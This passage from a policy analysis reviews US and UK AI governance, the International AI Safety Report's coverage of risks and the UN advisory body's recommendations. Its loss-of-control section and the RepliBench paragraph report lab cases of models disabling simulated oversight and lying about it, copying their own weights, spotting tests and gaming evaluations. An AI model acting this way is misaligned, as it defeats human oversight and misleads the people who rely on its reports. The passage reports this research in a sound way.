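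Officials met the order's 1 August deadline for the framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House confirmed this two days later without giving details. The White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

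A few terms of Trump's AI framework have leaked. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies submit closed models voluntarily, and the framework doesn't restrict open models after their release, when anyone can download them. That leaves a large gap, since a criminal can use a downloaded model without the developer's supervision.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing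 Framework*. Outsiders therefore have to take the administration's word that the task is done, and they cannot check whether the framework is adequate.

Capacity is also a problem. The Brennan Center points out that the government had cut a third of the staff at its main civilian cybersecurity agency, which shares responsibility for the tests. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse it was supposed to lead.

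### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain changed its AI institute without repealing anything, because a minister can redefine such a body by announcement. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government said it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

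#### The government's reasons

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better matched a focus on serious risks with security implications. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He thought the public expected this focus from such an institute, and pointed to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security. He also created a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

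Kyle wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for tools against discrimination. The funding suggests a much smaller effort than the institute's. The government launched the challenge in October 2023 with up to £400,000, while the institute's forerunner started with £100 million.

Britain may also have had a diplomatic reason. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, thought that Britain was aligning itself with Trump. Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration that same week. Meyer's inference rests on timing, and ministers gave other reasons for both decisions.

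#### How much changed?

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security", and Kyle insisted that its work "won't change". This fits the institute's early priorities, since the summit that launched it was mostly about frontier risks, but it does not fit the remit, in which Sunak had explicitly named bias. Meyer notes that the institute had invited grant applications for research on societal risks and had looked at how AI might reinforce bias in transport or emergency services.

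Meyer also wrote that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI that escapes human control. Kyle's letter contradicts this. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he wrote that risks might come from malicious people and also "from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore these risks.

The institute's later work supports Kyle on that point. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests whether a model has the skills it would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining money and computers. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The fund made its first grants in February 2026.

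The institute also continued to study some of AI's present effects on society. With university researchers, it ran experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with AI models, and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, a third of people in a British survey had used AI for emotional support or social contact. But the institute gave up its work on discrimination, the harm for which the evidence was already strongest.

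#### Three objections

The most direct objection came from Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London. He told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. He also thought it unclear who would deal with these harms instead. Kyle's letter later named a responsible department, but no body with staff or access to models comparable to the AI Security Institute's.

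Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He was mainly worried about the data that companies use to train AI. He argued that if the government withdrew from that question, the largest internet platforms would settle it in private.

The AI Now Institute's complaint was about security and did not mention bias. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was concerned about the partnership between Britain's AI Security Institute and the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. She argued that frontier models are themselves a security risk, because attackers can exploit their flaws or extract sensitive training data. She welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate this, but feared that superficial tests would make unsafe military systems appear safe.

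### Security and rights, or present and future?

Both governments may have kept what they could describe as security or crime and cut what they saw as a matter of rights. A preference for catastrophic risks over present harms would not explain why Britain dropped discrimination but continued to cover fraud and child abuse material. The table compares ten items with each explanation.

| Item | Kind of risk | Subject | What happened | Fits "future over present"? | Fits "security over rights"? |
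|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, UK institute | Present | Rights | Cut | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud, UK institute | Present | Crime | Kept | No | Yes |
| Child abuse material, UK institute | Present | Crime | Kept | No | Yes |
| Loss of control, UK institute | Catastrophic | Security | Kept | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual deepfakes, US | Present | Crime | Strengthened | No | Yes |
| State discrimination laws, US | Present | Rights | Challenged in court | Yes | Yes |
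| Safeguards on government AI, US | Present | Rights | Mostly kept | No | No |
| DNA-synthesis screening, US | Catastrophic | Security | Renewed | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary tests of models, US | Catastrophic | Security | Expanded | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory company reports, US | Catastrophic | Security | Cut | No | No |

"Security over rights" fits eight of the ten items and "future over present" fits five. The exact counts mean little, because another reader could choose different items or label them differently. For example, counting sexual deepfakes as a violation of the right to privacy would reduce the eight to seven. But the three items on fraud, child abuse material and sexual deepfakes are hard to explain if the governments chose what to keep and cut by whether a harm was present or future.

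Neither explanation accounts for the same two items, which suggests that the American administration also cared about who had to bear the burden. It ended compulsory reports by AI companies, although they concerned weapons and cyberattacks. It kept most safeguards on government AI, although they concerned rights, because they bind only agencies. The preference for sparing companies also has exceptions. The law on intimate images puts a duty on private platforms, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a heavy burden on Anthropic as soon as officials saw an urgent threat.

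In both countries, "security" usually implies an offender, such as a hacker, a fraudster, a terrorist or a hostile state. A benefits system that wrongly accuses poor families has no such offender, which may be why neither government's security body covers it. The two bodies differ on loss of control, which also has no offender. Kyle's letter covers it as a risk that comes from the models themselves, while the American centre's remit does not mention it.

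## The International AI Safety Report: scope, text and use

The International AI Safety Report is a review of scientific evidence that Britain commissioned at the Bletchley summit. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, which gave up its work on bias in February 2025, hosts the secretariat. The report has no legal force. Its influence depends on which risks it covers, how much space it gives each one and how confidently it describes the evidence.

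### Who writes and oversees it

Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and has final responsibility for it. A team of writers, mostly from universities and research groups, drafts the text. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, Bengio (2024) wrote that the British government's agreement to give the scientists complete independence was important to him. The government provides staff and operational support through the AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

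Governments and international bodies nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Panel members also helped shape the scope of the interim report. For the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the panel's role as "technical feedback only". Nominating a panel member does not mean that a government endorses the findings.

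The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had a panel of nominees from 30 countries, including an official from the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 panel had nominees from all of these countries except the United States. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. Researchers at American universities still helped to write and review it, so the absence of a US nominee affected the report's political support more than its expertise.

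Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but they reviewed drafts of both full editions. The 18 corporate reviewers in 2026 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Civil society groups also reviewed that edition, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose associate director had objected when Britain's institute dropped bias as a focus. The writers also cite evidence from AI companies and mark those references with an asterisk.

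### Why it makes no policy recommendations

Bengio wanted the 2025 edition to be highly relevant to AI policy without telling governments what to do. He left policymakers to judge how to balance AI's opportunities against its risks, and how cautious to be about a risk that remains ambiguous. Evidence can inform these judgements but cannot settle them, because they depend on what people value. Leaving out recommendations also has a practical advantage, because China, the European Union and the United States regulate AI very differently and all three had nominees on the panel in 2025.

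The interim report did not keep strictly to this rule. It argued in its conclusion that the precautionary principle implies "an urgent need" to build consensus and put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. That comes close to a recommendation, although it concerns research and attention more than law.

### Why it covers only general-purpose AI

The interim report gave three reasons for leaving out narrow AI, which can do only one task or a few similar ones. The writers had little time, general-purpose AI had advanced fastest, and researchers had studied its risks less. In 2025 Bengio repeated the last two reasons but not the first.

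The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that narrow AI can cause serious damage, such as biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations. It uses evidence about narrow AI where relevant, but does not assess the risks of narrow AI as a subject. This excludes a large part of the present harms that Executive Order 14110 and M-24-10 dealt with, since most systems that score borrowers, screen tenants or forecast crime are narrow. The Dutch risk profiles and the biased healthcare algorithm would also fall outside the report's scope.

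Whether a product falls within the report's scope depends on the model it uses, not the harm it does. Suppose an employer screens job applicants with a tool built on the model behind a chatbot. Under the 2025 definition, the tool counts as general-purpose AI even if it only screens applicants. A tool that uses a statistical model trained only on records of past hires would be narrow and out of scope, though a rejected applicant could suffer the same discrimination from either tool.

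The preference for less-studied risks also makes the report less likely to cover present harms. It leaves out scoring systems partly because researchers have documented discrimination by them for years. Their omission therefore doesn't mean the experts thought the damage was small.

### How many pages each risk gets

All three versions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise when society adopts AI widely. The table gives the approximate length of each section, measured from its first page to the first page of the next section. The interim version's sections are so short that one page makes a large difference.

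| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious use** | **6** | **26** | **26** |
| Fake content, fraud and other crime | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation of opinion | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| **Malfunctions** | **7** | **22** | **13** |
| Unreliable systems | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | 2 | 8 | No section |
| Loss of control | 3 | 10 | 8 |
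| **Systemic risks** | **9** | **39** | **12** |
| Jobs | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Global divide in AI research | 1 | 4 | No section |
| Market concentration | 2, with environment | 5 | No section |
| Environment | Counted above | 11 | No section |
| Privacy | 1 | 5 | No section |
| Copyright | 2 | 5 | No section |
| Human autonomy | No section | No section | 7 |
| **Total** | **22** | **87** | **51** |

The 2024 and 2025 reports had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration, but the 2026 report dropped all five. Together they had taken up 34 of the 87 pages on risks (39%). The environment section had been the longest in 2025, one page longer than the section on loss of control. The 2026 report also dropped the section on the global divide in AI research, which concerns poorer countries' dependence on a few richer ones.

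The sections on catastrophic risks (biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control) shrank from 19 pages to 15, but their share of the pages on risks rose from 22% to 29% because the other risk sections shrank more.

How much the share of pages on present harms fell depends on which sections are counted. A strict count includes only fake content, bias and privacy, which cover most of the standard examples of present harm. A broad count adds unreliable systems, market concentration, the environment, copyright and human autonomy. For each count, the table below shows the pages on present harms as a share of those pages plus the pages on weapons and loss of control. It leaves out cyberattacks, manipulation, jobs and the research divide, which could be classed as either present harms or catastrophic risks.

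| Present harms' share of pages | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count | 44% | 49% | 25% |
| Broad count | 67% | 69% | 53% |

Both counts fell sharply in 2026. But in the broad count, present harms still have slightly more pages than catastrophic risks, so the 2026 edition is not about catastrophe alone.

The chapters on solutions also changed. The interim report had about three pages on making general-purpose AI fairer, including the argument that some mathematical definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The 2025 edition had about six pages on technical methods for protecting privacy. The 2026 edition has no separate section on either subject.

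### Why those topics disappeared

Bengio and colleagues say that after "extensive consultation" they narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics that the 2025 edition covered and this one does not. The footnote doesn't mention market concentration or the research divide.

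The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives two reasons for focusing on frontier AI risks: careful analysis helps most where uncertainty is greatest, and the report should complement broader assessments, including that of the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs. The report cites the Bletchley Declaration in support and follows the half of it that deals with frontier AI.

The argument from uncertainty explains only some of the choices. Some of the risks classed as "emerging" already have victims. Bengio and colleagues kept fake content even though they considered the evidence of its harms robust, and they dropped bias after the 2025 edition had reported that new research was revealing subtler forms of it. The link to frontier AI explains the difference better, because more capable models make more convincing fakes, while even a very simple system can make biased decisions.

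The argument that the International AI Safety Report can leave some harms to other bodies holds only if those bodies cover them. The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five months after the Safety Report's second edition. The UN report's seven subject areas include human rights and environmental implications, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Britain used the same reasoning before the Bletchley summit, when it left bias and discrimination to other forums.

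There is no direct evidence that the host pressured the writers to make the cuts, though the timing could suggest it, since the AI Security Institute dropped bias a year before the report did. The writers had full discretion over the content, and the cuts included copyright and the environment, which had little to do with the institute's change of name.

### How firmly it states the evidence

Comparing successive editions shows how the writers' confidence changed. The table uses the summaries of each version.

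| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and sexual deepfakes | Relatively well documented | Well established, but no reliable figures on frequency | Well documented, but limited data on prevalence and severity |
| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | AI capable of low- and medium-complexity tasks | Criminals and state-linked groups actively using AI |
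| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems pose this risk | One system sometimes better at planning than experts with internet access | Several developers unable to rule out that their models could help novices |
| Loss of control | Broad consensus that current systems lack the capabilities | Same consensus, with modest advances in relevant capabilities | Current systems still incapable, but improving in relevant areas |

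The International AI Safety Report's wording on cyberattacks and biological weapons became much firmer in under two years, while its wording on loss of control changed less. The report stated confidently from the start that the harm from fraud and deepfakes was real, but the second edition still had no good measure of how common that harm was.

#### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

The 2026 edition describes real cases in which criminals cloned a voice or face to commit fraud. Some executives transferred millions to the criminals, and other people sent smaller sums to someone posing as a relative. In one study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time.

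Bengio and colleagues' evidence on sexual deepfakes includes surveys as well as cases. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. Another study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. In an experiment, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people identified correctly from 10.7% to 21.6%, but people still missed most of them.

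Most of the other evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, which are a poor guide to frequency. Embarrassed victims may not report what happened, and a rise in reports can reflect more press coverage as well as more crime. The International AI Safety Report therefore treats the harm as real but its scale as uncertain.

#### Loss of control

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a set of hypothesised scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It reports that some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report does not endorse any of these views or give a probability.

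They divided the question into three conditions, all of which would have to be met:

- **Capability:** a system must be able to undermine human control, for example by deceiving the people who monitor it, carrying out long plans or copying itself to other computers.
- **Propensity:** it must tend to use those abilities in harmful ways. Someone might instruct it to, or training might give it a goal its developers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.
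- **Opportunity:** people must deploy it where it can do damage, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to make payments.

The direct evidence comes from laboratory tests. Some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In another test, a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own code and weights. Some models' reasoning also mentioned that they might be in a test, which makes test results harder to trust.

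Bengio and colleagues cautioned against inferring too much from this. The researchers had set up the situations, and the models usually failed in basic ways or left signs that observers noticed. A real loss of control would require several abilities to work together over long periods, which the writers judged to be beyond 2025 systems. They also noted that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their judgement about 2025 systems may therefore soon be out of date.

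The sections on fake content and loss of control rest on different kinds of evidence. Researchers can count victims of deepfakes but don't know how many they have missed. There are no victims of loss of control to count, and the case for concern depends on whether behaviour in a staged test predicts behaviour in the world. The section on loss of control runs to eight pages and the one on fake content to five. These lengths reflect how much explaining each subject needed, and are little evidence of which the writers thought more dangerous.

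### The evidence dilemma

The report's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma". AI can change faster than researchers can study its effects, so a government may have to choose between acting early on limited evidence and waiting for good evidence. Early measures may turn out to be useless or harmful, but by the time good evidence is available, the damage may already have happened or it may be too late to prevent more.

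Bengio illustrated the speed of change with students' use of general-purpose AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of the technology becoming available. A school that waited for a careful study would have been too late to prepare, and the same delay would matter far more if the risk were a biological attack.

The 2025 edition describes two approaches that might ease the dilemma. In the first, a company or government decides in advance what evidence would trigger a safeguard, such as a test showing that a model can help a novice make a weapon, so nobody has to bear the burden of the safeguard until that evidence appears. In the second, a developer must provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, so a lack of evidence delays the release rather than the protection.

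Both arrangements need trustworthy tests. By 2026 the International AI Safety Report had found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous ability could then go undetected, and the safeguard would never take effect. The evidence is also thin partly because companies keep much of the relevant information secret and share only some of it. The safety results that American companies gave the Commerce Department under Biden's order are one example.

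The dilemma applies less to many present harms. There is already plenty of evidence about biased benefits software, for example, so a government can't use a lack of evidence to justify delay. The idea is therefore most useful to people who want early action on catastrophic risks. The International AI Safety Report did not recommend early action, but its description of the dilemma tends to favor it, because acting too early mainly risks a bad policy, while acting too late could lead to severe and permanent harm.

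The UN panel took up the same problem in July 2026. According to Xinhua, the panel warned that governments need evidence to regulate AI well but may get it too late to act.

### Key Updates and the problem of speed

The first full edition was out of date by the time it appeared. It covered evidence gathered up to 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done far better than earlier models on several hard tests. Bengio added a note about these results at the front, admitting that he had until recently thought one of them was out of reach.

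Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explained that they had therefore begun to publish shorter Key Updates between editions. There were two in 2025:

- **October:** in the foreword to the first Key Update, which the UK government issued, Bengio described models that reason step by step and work alone for longer. He named biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight of AI as the areas where this created new challenges.
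- **November:** the second, also from the UK government, covered safeguards and risk management. The number of AI companies with a framework for managing risk had more than doubled in 2025, but it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

The updates' choice of subjects anticipated the narrower 2026 edition. It also follows from their purpose, because a report on what has changed since January will favour risks that grow with each new model and leave out present harms that persist at the same level.

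Researchers were still citing the February 2026 edition that autumn. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) lists it with the UN panel's preliminary report. But the February edition relies on evidence from before December 2025, so it predates Anthropic's Mythos. Readers should check its statements about what AI cannot yet do against newer sources.

### The Paris summit

The 2025 edition was written for the AI Action Summit, which France hosted that February. In a joint foreword, the French and British technology ministers wrote that the report "lays the foundation for important discussions" at the summit, and that nobody would adopt AI without safety.

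The summit's declaration had a different emphasis. It called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe, according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It, US Won’t Join International Treaty*. The headline's "treaty" is misleading because the declaration was a non-binding political statement.

| Theme of the declaration | Closest section of the 2025 edition | Pages |
|---|---|---|
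| Inclusive | Global divide in AI research | 4 |
| Open | Models that anyone can download | 8 |
| Ethical | Bias and privacy | 13 |
| Sustainable | Environment | 11 |
| Safe | Weapons, cyberattacks, reliability and loss of control | 30 |

The declaration therefore overlapped with much of the report, but three of the declaration's five themes match sections that the writers later cut. Safety was one of those five themes, whereas the report had treated everything else as part of safety.

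Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and the United States refused to sign the declaration. Britain also refused, although it had commissioned the report and its technology secretary had signed the foreword weeks before. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*.

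Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the report's senior advisers, thought the summit had moved away from AI risk towards "commercial opportunities", according to an article in The Straits Times. The article blamed American pressure more than the French hosts for pushing talks on risk into side meetings. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* likewise called the summit a major shift in global policy, but added that the meetings at Bletchley and Seoul had also avoided binding regulation.

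The Paris summit does not fit the distraction argument well. Governments there gave less attention to catastrophic risks than at Bletchley, but the main competing priority was economic growth, and present harms did not gain the time or authority that catastrophic risks lost.

### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote in a foreword to the second edition that the summit would showcase the report.

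Another foreword, by India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, shows how the host's priorities differed from the writers'. He argued that for India and other developing countries, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. The 2026 edition had just dropped the section on the global research divide, which covered these subjects. Vaishnaw also listed concentration of power among the challenges the report reviews, but the edition has no section on it.

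The day before the summit's declaration was due, Vaishnaw told reporters that there was "huge consensus" on it and that he hoped more than 80 countries would endorse it, according to Common Dreams. A text that so many governments can accept has to be general. Diplomats usually have to find wording that hides disagreements, which the International AI Safety Report could describe and leave open.

The report also had a rival at the summit in the UN's own scientific panel. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments that policy "cannot be built on guesswork", which is an argument for a document like Bengio's. But he said that the UN's effort to put science at the centre of cooperation starts with its panel.

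### Other official uses

The clearest example of a minister using the report is Peter Kyle's letter on the AI Security Institute's new remit, which cited it. The edition he cited also had eight pages on bias, a subject he was removing from the institute's work. Because the International AI Safety Report doesn't rank risks or recommend policies, a minister can quote the part that supports a decision and ignore the rest.

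Other governments have used the report as background. *International AI safety report 2026*, a page by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises the findings for the public and gives one example from each of the three groups of risks: cyberattacks, misleading information and effects on jobs. The page covers some present harms but not discrimination.

These examples show that officials read and cite the report, but not that any government spent money or changed a law because of it. Such an effect would be hard to trace, since the report contains no proposals that a government could be seen to adopt.

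### Criticisms and replies

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the advisory panel, found the interim report's tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also thought the lack of any discussion of human rights assessments was a significant omission. These assessments examine how an AI system might affect people's rights, and are done before anyone builds or deploys it. He asked future editions to discuss regulation alongside technical solutions.

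Bengio published these objections in an annex. In a separate note, he attributed gaps in the interim report to the short time available and promised more on the environment and the global divide. The 2025 edition had sections on both subjects, totalling 15 pages, but the 2026 edition dropped them. The 2025 edition also added a passage near the front stating that AI is helpful most of the time in most applications. The report left out regulation because of its rule against policy advice, and neither full edition has a section on human rights assessments.

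*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the first full edition from the standpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in their whole setting, including the people and organisations involved. The paper praises the report for admitting that tests of AI often miss hazards, but objects that its chapter on solutions is mainly about technical fixes. It also distinguishes reliability from safety. The healthcare algorithm that measured need by past spending, for example, could have predicted costs perfectly and still discriminated against Black patients.

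The 2026 edition partly meets this criticism, though perhaps not in response to the paper. The chapter previously called "Technical approaches to risk management" is now called "Risk management". It has about 15 pages on how organisations manage risk and eight on how society can withstand the failures that safeguards don't prevent, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure. But the report still wouldn't cover an algorithm like the one in the healthcare case, because it is too narrow.

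## The UN advisory body's report and what member states adopted

Bengio's group reviewed the evidence on AI risks but left governments to decide what to do. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had meanwhile appointed 39 people to the High-level Advisory Body on AI to recommend how countries should govern AI together. They published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024.

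The advisory body's members came from both sides of the debate over AI risk. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Abeba Birhane was known for research on racist and sexist material in AI training data. Executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also took part, and Google's James Manyika was one of the two co-chairs. The report represents a majority consensus, so no member had to endorse every point.

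The advisory body also consulted more than 500 experts in 18 "deep dives". The listed subjects included children, gender, agriculture, religion, and peace and security, but not loss of control.

### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

The advisory body called listing every AI risk "a fool's errand" because the technology changes too fast. It instead grouped risks by asking who could be harmed, where, and who should be accountable. The four groups are risks to individuals, to politics and society, to the economy and to the environment. These groups include both present harms and possible catastrophes. For example, the risks to individuals' physical and mental integrity include loneliness and medical diagnosis as well as lethal autonomous weapons and AI's interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems.

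| Risk | Place in the classification | What the advisory body wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Individuals (dignity); politics and society (unfair treatment of groups) | Human rights law as the basis of all AI governance |
| Autonomous weapons | Individuals (physical integrity); politics and society (security) | A treaty by 2026, and a ban on AI that selects and attacks targets by itself |
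| Loss of control | None | Continued monitoring, and perhaps a new agency later |

The entry closest to loss of control is "loss of human autonomy". It is listed with manipulation and deception, so it seems to mean people losing the ability to make their own choices rather than losing control of an AI system.

Sorting risks by who is vulnerable works well for harms that fall unequally. When the advisory body considered children, it arrived at specific measures, such as assessing a system's effects on children and not using children as subjects for AI experiments. The method is less useful for loss of control, which could endanger everyone. It also gives no way to compare the likelihood or severity of two risks.

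### The survey of experts

In May 2024 the office of the UN's technology envoy surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries for the advisory body. It invited people from its own networks and the body's, then sought more from regions often left out of discussions of AI. Half the respondents came from the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia.

Respondents rated their concern, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. The table shows nine of the 14.

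| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
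| Environmental harm | 55% | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| Harm to workers | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of control | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

The last two were the only harms of the 14 that did not concern a majority of respondents. But the question covered only 18 months, so this is weak evidence that the experts dismissed loss of control. Someone who expected it in ten years, and thought it could kill millions, could reasonably have answered "not concerned". The respondents were also not a random sample of experts.

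On average, experts from outside the Western group were more concerned about losing control of AI than those within it, even though critics often describe this fear as a preoccupation of rich countries. The gap of 0.34 points (before rounding) was the second largest in the survey, and larger than the gap on discrimination. Giving poorer countries a bigger role in AI governance would therefore not necessarily move attention from catastrophic risks to present harms.

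Gender made a larger difference on discrimination. Women's average was 4.21 and men's was 3.61. On autonomous actions the averages were 3.26 and 3.01.

### From the interim report to the final one

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had published an interim report in December 2023 that set out five principles and seven functions for international institutions. The functions ranged from soft ones, such as scanning for new risks, to hard ones, such as making states comply with agreed rules. The body's press release for the report, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), mentioned emergency response and "binding accountability norms" among the functions.

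The final report kept the principles but did not recommend the hard functions. Some people who commented on the interim version said that states would first need treaties, and that nobody had yet made the case for giving an institution such powers. Others wanted an institution to have those powers, and some asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

### The seven recommendations

| Recommendation | Task | What it mainly serves |
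|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Yearly reports on AI's abilities, benefits and risks, with extra reports on new risks | Both kinds of risk, and development |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Meetings twice a year to compare policies and, voluntarily, share serious AI incidents | Both kinds of risk |
| 3. Standards exchange | A register of definitions and tests, and a search for gaps | Both kinds of risk |
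| 4. Capacity development network | Linked centres offering training, computing power and data | Access to AI |
| 5. Global fund | Money and donated resources for countries that lack them | Access to AI |
| 6. Global data framework | Shared principles and model contracts for training data | Access to AI, and some present harms |
| 7. AI office | A small UN team to support the other six | The other recommendations |

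The first three of the seven recommendations would help governments understand and discuss both present harms and catastrophic risks. The next three mainly concern who gets to build and use AI. The advisory body estimated that closing the worst gaps in access would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind donations. None of the seven is specifically about discrimination, fraud, weapons or loss of control.

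#### Is inequality a third agenda?

Unequal access to AI doesn't fit easily under either present harms or catastrophic risks. A farmer with no AI adviser in her own language hasn't been harmed by an AI system and isn't facing a catastrophe. The advisory body still counted "underuse of AI" among the economic risks, and warned that poorer countries could miss the technology's benefits.

This agenda would spread AI, which can conflict with the restraints that people worried about discrimination or loss of control usually want. For example, models that anyone can download give poorer countries a cheap way to build their own tools, but they are also easier to misuse.

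The agendas also overlap. When training data leaves out many of the world's languages and cultures, the people left out benefit less from AI and may also suffer from its bias. Inequality can also be a present harm when a few companies use their control of AI to gain wealth and power.

The advisory body had some evidence that the gap was large. None of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country, though this is a rough measure because most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs. In a second survey, of about 120 experts, 46% thought AI would probably make a major contribution to the UN's development goals in richer countries within three years, but only 21% expected this in poorer countries.

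Much of what the advisory body proposed does not fit a simple division between present harms and catastrophic risks. India's technology minister later made a similar argument in his foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

### The 118 countries left out

The advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies, and a Council of Europe treaty process. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 had taken part in none of them.

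| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also stressed in a 2024 press release, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals*, that only seven countries had joined all seven initiatives. That number is less informative because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, which has only seven member countries.

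The figure of 118 also depends on the sample, which leaves out purely regional agreements, two General Assembly resolutions on AI, and the ethics recommendation of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Many of the 118 countries had therefore joined some discussion of AI, but not the smaller meetings where richer countries set much of the agenda. According to the advisory body, those meetings gave little attention to computing power, training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and AI in armed conflict. The first two subjects concern access, so the missing countries' priorities were only partly about present harms.

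### What would trigger an international agency

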